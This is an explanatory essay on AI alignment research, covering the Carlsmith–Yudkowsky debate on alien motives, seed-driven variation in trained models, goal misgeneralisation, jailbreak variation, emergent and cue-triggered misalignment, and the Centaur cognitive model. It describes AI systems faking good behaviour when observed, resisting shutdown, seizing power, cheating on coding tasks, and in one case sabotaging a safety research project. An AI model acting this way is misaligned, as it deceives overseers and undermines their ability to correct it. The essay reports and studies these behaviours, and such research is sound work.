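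Familiar kinds of minds have this problem too. Tax advisers, for example, look for the nearest unblocked strategy as part of their job. In his November 2025 essay on the book's argument, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that the worry applies even to an AI that closely follows human ideals of duty and virtue. If its motivation to bring about some long-term outcome is strong enough and it has enough routes to power, one of those routes will probably break none of its rules. The risk depends on how hard the system searches and how many routes it has, whatever process produced it.

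If the prohibition has too little weight, the system breaks it when the stakes are high. Making it absolute creates another problem, because the system may then put avoiding any chance of a violation above everything else. An office agent with an absolute ban on unauthorised access, for example, might refuse to open any file whose owner it couldn't confirm. Carlsmith's best guess is that such constraints should have finite weight, so someone has to choose the right amount.

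### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith finds it plausible that current methods produce strange motives. He cites an OpenAI model whose private reasoning about whether to cheat kept returning to meaningless phrases about "illusions" and "marinade". But he doesn't think the book shows that such motives are typical, or that they would lead to disaster if they were.

Carlsmith begins with the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't give people the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. Developers, by contrast, first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing. By the time they start rewarding it for honesty or helpfulness, it has already learned something about what people mean by those words, so the reward may give it goals based on those existing concepts. Researchers who look inside models often find features that people can recognise,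 although Carlsmith concedes that researchers may mainly report the recognisable ones.

A system can know what honesty means without being honest. One commenter on the essay also doubted that it matters which ideas a model learns quickly or easily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion word fragments, which the commenter estimated would take a person 20,000 years to read without a break. With so much text, the model could learn an easy human-like concept first and later replace it with a stranger one that predicted the text slightly better. Human writing therefore makes human concepts available to the model, but those concepts may not guide its actions.

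In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed users with its erratic behaviour, and people who worry about AI took this as a sign that such systems are hard to control. Carlsmith's second point is that anyone who learns from Sydney should also learn from the many later chatbots that didn't behave this way. He must be right, because if an observation makes a hypothesis more likely, its absence has to make the hypothesis less likely.

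But the two changes needn't be the same size. Suppose the chance of an alarming incident in a given month is 20% if training tends to produce alien motives and 5% if it doesn't. An incident then multiplies the odds of alien motives by four, while a quiet month multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the months are independent, it would take about eight quiet months to cancel one incident. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky and Soares by arguing that good behaviour is weak evidence on their view, since they hadn't expected bad cases this early anyway. The commenter's example was a system that cares only about reward, which would work well until it could escape its overseers' control and then stop. If both hypotheses predict the same behaviour until then, quiet months can't help us tell which is true, however many there are.

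Carlsmith's main objection is about how good the motives have to be. Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to make a powerful AI safe. A *sovereign* AI wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people could let it run the future without being able to correct it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but still accepts correction and doesn't seize power. Carlsmith agrees that nobody could build a trustworthy sovereign with current methods. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, and argues that this goal leaves much more room for error.

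To show why, he imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training and testing. The difference causes trouble only if there is an action that the first AI would refuse and the second wouldn't, and that action comes up in actual use and is seriously harmful. A difference between the two concepts guarantees at most that the AIs would disagree about some action. People's ideas of honesty differ too, and we don't conclude that a friend with slightly different views on white lies will defraud us.

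Carlsmith thinks that refusing harmful actions is more like recognising cats in photographs than producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers fail on some doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they handle most new photographs well enough. Producing the most cat-like image would be more demanding, because searching for the maximum turns up whatever errors the classifier's concept of a cat contains. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies, even one that would avoid five later, and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds rather than looking for the most honest one.

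Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents won't keep rules of this sort, because they will come to act as if they were maximising a single consistent measure of value. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Carlsmith answers that an agent that refuses to lie can have consistent preferences at each moment. He also asks how much such inconsistencies harm an agent in practice, since slight harm would put little pressure on it to change.

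### Wanting something and going after it

Even an ambitious system may decide that a misdeed isn't worthwhile. Carlsmith lists four things that affect this decision, and a simple way to combine them is to suppose that the system misbehaves only if

pG − (1 − p)F − I > C.

Here p is the chance of success, and G is how much the system values what it would gain, which Carlsmith calls ambition. F is how much it dislikes a failed attempt, I is how much it dislikes the methods required, and C is how content it would be with the best permitted option. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky and Soares as assuming that the system is so powerful that p is close to 1, and that it has so many routes to success that I is close to zero for at least one. The condition then reduces to G > C, which a single open-ended drive is enough to meet. For less capable systems with restricted options, the other terms can outweigh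 the ambition.

This is a good reply about taking over the world, which would be difficult and risky for any system now in use. It is less reassuring about petty misconduct. The manager's password works the first time, the agent faces no penalty it cares about, and the permitted option leaves the claim unfiled. An overseer of ordinary software agents will meet many cases in which misconduct is easy and carries almost no risk for the agent, so the system's aversion to the method must be enough on its own to prevent it.

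One of the commenters doubted that training produces much of this aversion. The commenter suggested that the human brain rewards thoughts of being a good person, so norms become part of what people want. Developers mostly reward AIs for results, so a rule against a bad method might remain external to a planner that is still searching for ways to get the result. This is conjecture, but it describes the kind of system for which the nearest unblocked strategy would be most troublesome.

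Yudkowsky also denies that the book depends on AIs narrowly missing the right values. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too crude for such a near miss. He expects developers to get parts of a system's objective roughly right on the training data, but he expects the outcome that best satisfies that objective to be very different from the one they hoped for. Carlsmith's example of honesty and schmonesty assumes a small difference, so it doesn't answer the worry that the differences will be large. The size of the difference still has to be measured, though, because calling the motives alien doesn't establish it.

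### From safe situations to dangerous ones

The measurement is hardest to make where it matters most. Carlsmith calls a situation a *dangerous input* if it gives the system a real chance of succeeding at what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Overseers can't simply try the system in that situation to see what happens, because they might not be able to recover from a bad result. They have to predict its behaviour from safe situations and be right the first time. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", and divides the work into four steps:

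1. Get the system to follow instructions in safe situations, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking, which here means behaving well in order to mislead its overseers about what it will do later.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from some safe situations to others, until the overseers can predict what it will do in the dangerous situations it will actually meet.
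4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour in those situations.

Carlsmith thinks the second step is probably the hardest, because a system that was good at faking its motives would behave exactly like a well-motivated one whenever it thought it was being observed. The fourth step seems comparatively easy to him, since most reasonable instructions already exclude sabotage and theft.

He illustrates the third step with a button that gives an AI extra computing power, which would help with almost any task. The developers train the AI to leave the button alone, but they never let it talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To find out whether it will press the button when it first meets one, they can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then introduce them one group at a time and see whether the AI still leaves the button alone.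 If it does, and it isn't faking, that is strong evidence that it will also leave the button alone when it meets Dolphins fans.

The inference works because meeting Dolphins fans is much like meeting Jets fans, but the first real opportunity to seize power may not be much like anything before it. Carlsmith suggests that power could change how a system behaves, as it does with people. A wider choice of actions could show that its refusals had been shallow, and greater intelligence could change how it understands its own rules. He also allows for causes that nobody has thought of, a category he says may be very large.

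Overseers could stage a false opportunity, but a sufficiently intelligent system might recognise it as false and wait for a real one. This difficulty mostly disappears in one case, when overseers check a random sample of real sessions and the system can't tell which ones. The checked sessions are then just like the unchecked ones, and Santos-Grueiro's bound makes average behaviour the same in both. The first serious misdeed could still happen in a session that nobody checks.

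Carlsmith also advises against giving a system new abilities and new opportunities at the same time. In a talk in December 2025, he imagined a computer emulation of a human brain. Its overseers could get to know it well and then give it an important job. They would be foolish to give it an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day it started, because the mind doing the job might no longer be the one they had tested. He criticises the book for conflating the two kinds of change. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that superintelligent systems constantly face radically new situations because they are more intelligent. Carlsmith grants that this could happen but thinks developers might prevent it by testing each new system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it any dangerous options.

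An audience member described a less orderly future in which, halfway through a period of very rapid progress, an AI invents a new kind of AI that works quite differently. A rival country has stolen the previous model, and the company has two months to put a million copies of the new system in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that such a change would be a good reason to doubt that earlier safety methods still worked.

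He also accepts that his third step requires predicting a system's behaviour, and that strange motives make this harder. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to turn down opportunities for power. He hopes that moderately capable systems will follow instructions about as well as current ones do, and that people can use their help to find a better method before building anything much more powerful.

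### Evidence that could decide between them

People disagree about whether human concepts guide a model's actions or only its conversation. Testers could train an agent not to use other people's credentials when it works with passwords, and then give it a colleague's door code, signing key or open browser session. A person would see that using any of these is wrong for the same reason. If the agent refuses to use any of them but still uses a password that its owner has properly shared with it, its rule follows the human concept. If it refuses only when the word "password" appears, its rule coincided with the concept only in training.

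The idea that an agent will switch to the nearest unblocked strategy can also be tested. Suppose an agent gets around a locked account improperly in 10% of trials, using a password in 8% and some other method in 2%. The developers then train it not to use passwords. If the total falls to about 2%, the prohibition works as a filter, as Carlsmith hopes. If it stays near 10%, the agent has switched methods. Repeating the test with more reasoning time would show whether a longer search finds more ways around the rule. The testers would have to count every improper method, including those they hadn't thought of, because otherwise they could mistake a switch to an uncounted method for successful training.

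Tests like the one with football fans can show how quickly good behaviour deteriorates as situations become less familiar. If the decline were gradual, overseers could extrapolate a little way beyond what they had tested. If behaviour instead collapsed as soon as a misdeed became likely to succeed, even in a harmless simulation, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Running the same tests on successive models would show whether more capable systems keep to their rules in situations further from their training than earlier systems did, or only in situations closer to it.

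The goals systems pursue when they misbehave are also evidence. In late 2025, Carlsmith observed that the known cases mostly involved goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. He had not seen a system reason that it was alien to humans, preferred a world they would find worthless, and should therefore deceive them. He said he would change his mind if such cases appeared. Their absence is weaker evidence if the systems that would reason this way can also hide their reasoning.

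## Models trained alike that differ outside the test set

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree about minds that differ from ours in kind, but two AI systems can have different ranges of action even when the same developer trained them on the same data with the same program. The program sets a neural network's internal numbers, called *weights*, to random starting values and shows the network the training examples in a random order. Both depend on a number called the *random seed*. Developers rarely care which seed they use, and if two networks trained with different seeds get the same test score, most people would treat them as interchangeable.

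### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) checked this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. All the copies began with the same *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The researchers then *fine-tuned* each copy, training it further on a particular task. The copies differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and in the starting weights of the small component that chose the final answer.

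The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On 9,815 new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples, and all 100 copies were right about 6,526 of them.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a second test, built to expose a shortcut. A model can do well on ordinary examples by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, the copies scored between 0.0% and 66.2%. Their average was 19%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut and a few had partly learned to do without it.

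Anyone who had trained only one copy would have drawn a conclusion about BERT that depended on luck. Researchers often train only one. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that the one a copy ends up with depends on chance. Later work on the same 100 copies supports this. Imagine a map on which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the model's error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the copies that used the shortcut and the copies that had learned some grammar lie in separate basins on this map. Each kind had settled at the bottom of its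 own basin, so further training on the same data would be unlikely to move it out.

Even on the second test, the copies often scored similarly. The best and worst copies were less than ten percentage points apart in more than half of its 30 subcategories, though they were more than 30 points apart in at least seven. Sometimes the copies agreed on the wrong answer. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers, but no copy got more than 4% of such sentence pairs right. A tester who looked only for disagreement between copies would have missed this mistake.

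### Underspecification

A year later, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reported similar variation in several other fields. The paper calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Which of these models it returns depends on an arbitrary detail such as the seed.

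They distinguish this from misleading training data. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so we should expect every copy to learn to use them. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, some copies may learn a faulty shortcut and others may not.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies that did slightly better on ordinary photographs didn't reliably do better on pixelated ones.

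The researchers also used photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Two copies gave different answers for 50.9% of these, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same types of object. Part of the increase must be due to difficulty, since the copies got only about 26% of the unusual photographs right and two wrong answers can easily differ. But copies of a larger and much more accurate classifier also disagreed more often on the unusual photographs, at 25.3% compared with 9.4%.

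The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a program that detects eye disease in diabetics varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the difference was probably not due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a program that classifies skin conditions seemed to vary more for two skin types, but chance could explain the result for one type (p = 0.29), and the researchers describe the result for the other (p = 0.03) as exploratory.

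An overseer should therefore treat a test result as evidence about the particular trained model that was tested. If the office's supplier retrains its agent on the same data with a new seed, the earlier records are weaker evidence about the new agent than one would expect from its identical score.

### Goal misgeneralisation

These models only labelled sentences and pictures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that act. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by *reinforcement learning*, which means it tried actions and received a reward for good results. It got ten points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

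During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether it tried to get the coin or to go right. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent dodged the monsters as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent in a new situation still acts competently but does badly because it appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

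An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only show that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, rather than to seek coins.

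Unlike the copies of BERT, the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with different seeds all behaved in much the same way, so comparing them with one another would have revealed nothing. Only moving the coin showed that they differed from the agent their designers thought they were training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin wherever it was.

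*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it didn't know at the start. During training, it shared the space with an expert that always took the right route, and it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner as its score fell further below zero, even though it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck would usually have left its score around zero, so the agent did worse by competently following the wrong partner than by getting stuck.

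*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that such examples tell us much about catastrophic risk: none of them comes close to the kind of misplaced goal that a catastrophe would require, and many depend on very simple systems. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, for instance, the agent kept collecting keys when it should have been opening chests, and any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. The point about the size of the errors is fair, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it, and errors short of catastrophe also matter to an overseer.

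### Repeated runs of newer language models

The closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), in which Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated the pretraining as well. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, changing only the seed. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models of a billion weights each. They tried 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request, 20 times each on every model and recorded how often it complied.

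For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these rates across prompts, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Two models that shared a pretraining run but not a safety-training seed had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models with separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. So using a separate pretraining run changed which prompts worked much more than changing the data did.

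Chang and colleagues twice repeated a pretraining run on their own hardware, using the original seed so that the starting weights and data order were the same. The new models resembled the original, and each other, barely more than models with different seeds did. Graphics processors don't carry out every calculation in exactly the same way each time, and the tiny differences add up over a long training run.

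A tester who finds a serious weakness in one model should expect to find it in models from other runs, but can't expect the weaknesses to rank in the same order. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data. But the same attack template, out of 91, was the most successful on both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

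Other comparisons of seeds found less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three language models on a wide range of grammatical constructions. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on its accuracy-based learning score, and the gap was at most 0.160 in nine out of ten conditions. The few constructions on which the seeds differed more tended to be difficult for all three models.

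*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different random seeds gave to the next word fragment. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more reliably about common word fragments than rare ones. This is some reason to expect less variation among the largest models, though perhaps not in the unusual situations that worry overseers most.

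Pretraining is expensive, so the models in these experiments are usually small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 new pretraining runs to study the effects of the seed, and the largest models had 410 million weights. Llama 3.1 405B has about a thousand times as many. The experiments also measure predictions, grammatical judgements and refusals, so they don't show how much two office agents trained alike would differ in what they do with a password.

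### Emergent misalignment

The copies discussed so far had the same training data. When a developer deliberately changes a model in one respect, it can also change in many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised dictators, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

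According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Betley and colleagues reported that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on narrow sets of medical, financial or sports examples. Each gave 1,344 answers to prompts from outside those fields, and the share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

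These rates depend on the prompts. The researchers chose ones that might bring out bad behaviour, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, so a rate of 20% isn't an estimate of how often a user with ordinary requests would get a harmful answer.

One control used the same flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the cause.

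Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with further controls. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, using three seeds per dataset. Incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects didn't. They also trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding inaccurate answers without showing it any examples of them. Misalignment appeared there too, so the model can't simply have been copying the tone of training examples.

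The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared the effects of secure and insecure code on 12 open models, 11 of them with two seeds. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly more misaligned with both seeds. In three others, the result was statistically significant with one seed but not the other, so a developer who tried only one seed on those models could have missed the problem.

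### The persona explanation

The leading explanation is that the model changes which character it simulates. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, said that a chatbot in effect simulates an assistant with a certain personality. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very strange character, and the model's pretraining text would contain few like it. A generally malicious character fits the same training examples and is much more common in that text. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can learn narrow habits.

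Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks down the model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features, and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. They named one that stood out the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models less misaligned. A version of o3-mini rewarded for insecure code also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

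Other experiments mostly support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of internal patterns that existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model without any bad training produced rates of up to 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. In the BERT experiment, by contrast, chance alone produced very different solutions.

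Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Training a model to answer as a villain may therefore do more to cause misalignment than training it on text about villains.

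### Misalignment that needs a cue

Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of fix may only hide the problem. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, could pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

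Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-formatted answers was still 22.3%.

The control with the security course was also less reassuring than it first seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on that data behaved well on the usual questions but showed significant misalignment when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. The educational justification in the training data had largely confined the bad behaviour to such prompts rather than preventing it.

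The clearest example for an overseer is a version of GPT-4o that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on a separate test of truthfulness. Its answers were always acceptable when it was asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% were misaligned when the same question was about the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

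Anyone comparing the two models on those tests would have found nothing wrong. How often the difference would matter in practice depends on how often people mention the sea, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. If one request in 200 mentioned it and 5% of the answers to those requests were misaligned, one answer in 4,000 would be misaligned because of it.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. A model that mostly deceives could therefore get the same overall score as one that mostly offers dangerous advice.

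Most of this evidence is what models write in conversation, and a suggestion to steal cargo does no harm unless somebody follows it. But in one case Evans described, a model tried to sabotage a safety research project while working as an agent on the project's code. Anthropic had trained the model in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks, but nobody had trained it to interfere with research.

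## People and machines that score alike and behave differently

The models in those experiments differed in a random seed or a few thousand training examples. A person and a language model have far less in common, but a developer can still train the model to predict people's choices very well. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They created Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

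The training data, called Psych-101, are written transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds, a set-up psychologists call a two-armed bandit.

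### What Centaur matched

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. A prediction that gives the person's choice a probability of 1 scores 0, and an even guess between two options scores 0.69. On participants whose data they had kept out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialist models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's choice. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

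Those participants were new but the experiments weren't, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on changed experiments. Its training data included a planning game about spaceships looking for treasure. On a version about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialist model scored 0.61 (lower is better). On a three-machine bandit task, a type absent from the training data, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialist model 0.98. But the specialist model was still using settings from a two-machine game, and a version fitted to the new game would surely have done better.

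The test furthest from the training data used logical reasoning problems, a subject Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Centaur's score means that it typically assigned a probability of only 19% to the participant's answer. Fine-tuning on other experiments evidently helped, but not enough to predict well how people reason.

Centaur also shared a human weakness. In one study, people predicted the moves of other people or an artificial player in simple economic games. Like the original participants, Centaur predicted people's moves well (64% correct) and the artificial player's badly (35%).

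### Predicting a person and acting alone

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time from a transcript of the person's actual choices up to that point. This makes the task easier than it sounds. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often than the other for 50 rounds, and then the odds reverse. Most people switch machines after a few losses. The rule "repeat the last choice" will predict nearly all their choices, because it is wrong only when they switch. But a program that used this rule to play the game itself would never switch.

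Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this example to explain why they let Centaur play alone, with its own choices going into the transcript. In the reversal game, Centaur had predicted choices better than Llama, but it adapted less when it played. In some runs, it stayed with the first machine long after the odds had reversed. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur hadn't trained on, requires players to work out an unstated rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors on it than people do.

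In the reversal game, the choices Centaur had to predict came from a simple learning formula rather than from people, which weakens the comparison. But people do adapt after such a reversal, so the runs in which Centaur never switched are still unlike human behaviour.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, which they regard as a much stronger test than prediction. On the horizon task, a bandit game in which players get either one free choice or six, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because Centaur, unlike people, didn't explore more when it had more choices left.

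The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Two players can earn the same total and explore equally often on average, even if only one takes into account how many choices remain. Still, a game from Centaur's training data should have been an easy case. The disagreement shows how much the verdict depends on which statistic researchers choose.

An office could make the same mistake if it tested the software agent by showing it the first half of each of the assistant's sessions and checking whether it would take the same next step she did. The agent might match her choice 99% of the time. But once it works alone, its first unusual step changes the files and messages it sees next. After a few such steps, it is in a situation she would never have created, and her record is no evidence of what either of them would do there.

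### Missing instructions and superhuman memory

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur understood the experiments. They took four tasks on which it had done especially well and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always press J. Either way, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the list of past choices, it still beat those models on two. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

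However, I would expect a good predictor to ignore the order to press J, because the transcript still contained the real participant's earlier choices, many of which weren't J. A reader would conclude from them that the participant was ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly worse in all the altered conditions than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

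Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments. They used smaller models that they had trained on the same data, eight of which went through this test. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived each change:

R = (chance score − score with the altered text) / (chance score − score with the full text).

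R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. Without the instructions, R was 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the past choices and a minimal instruction, it was −0.26. So the list of past choices can be enough on a few tasks, as Liu and Ding found, but usually isn't. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had never seen such vague transcripts, which could also explain why they did worse than chance.

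Other critics tested whether Centaur could do things that no person can. According to a *Science* news story that Kritik Bakis reposted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They also got it to respond in 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test.

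Recalling digits is a clear case of matching behaviour with a different range. A person and Centaur would both score 100% on lists of five digits, and a tester could give them thousands of such lists without finding a difference. One list of 20 would reveal the difference, because the digits remain in the text that a language model processes, whereas a person has to hold them in mind. Someone who knew this could have predicted the result without running any tests.

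Reaction times are less clear-cut. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer to make choices that Centaur was uncertain about, and that its uncertainty predicted their response times better than the other models' did. So Centaur contains information about how long people take, but it can evidently still respond faster than a person could.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on the spaceship game with no training on the game, only a description of how it works. If several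 different systems fit the same data, a good fit can't show which of them works as people do.

When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Binz and colleagues had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's results. The original paper already addresses some of the criticism with new experiments and sessions in which Centaur plays alone, but it doesn't address the point about memory. Psychologists may mainly want to know whether Centaur explains anything. An overseer can do without an explanation if the predictions hold in new situations, but Centaur's superhuman memory is a reason to doubt that they will.

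### Whether two systems make the same mistakes

A score shows how often a system is right, but not which items it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed *error consistency*, a measure of whether two systems fail on the same items more often than they would by chance.

If the systems are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction

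c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the items. If c_obs is the fraction on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose the assistant and the agent each handle 900 of 1,000 difficult claims correctly. Two unrelated systems with these scores would be expected to agree on 82% of claims by chance, since c_exp = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So if the assistant and the agent agree on 820 claims, κ is 0. If 50 of each one's 100 mistakes are on the same claims, they agree on 900 claims, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. If they fail on exactly the same 100 claims, κ is 1.

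Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with image classifiers on distorted pictures. The classifiers' errors overlapped strongly with one another's, even when their designs differed, but overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would produce. One classifier, designed to resemble the primate visual system, made errors much like those of a standard classifier.

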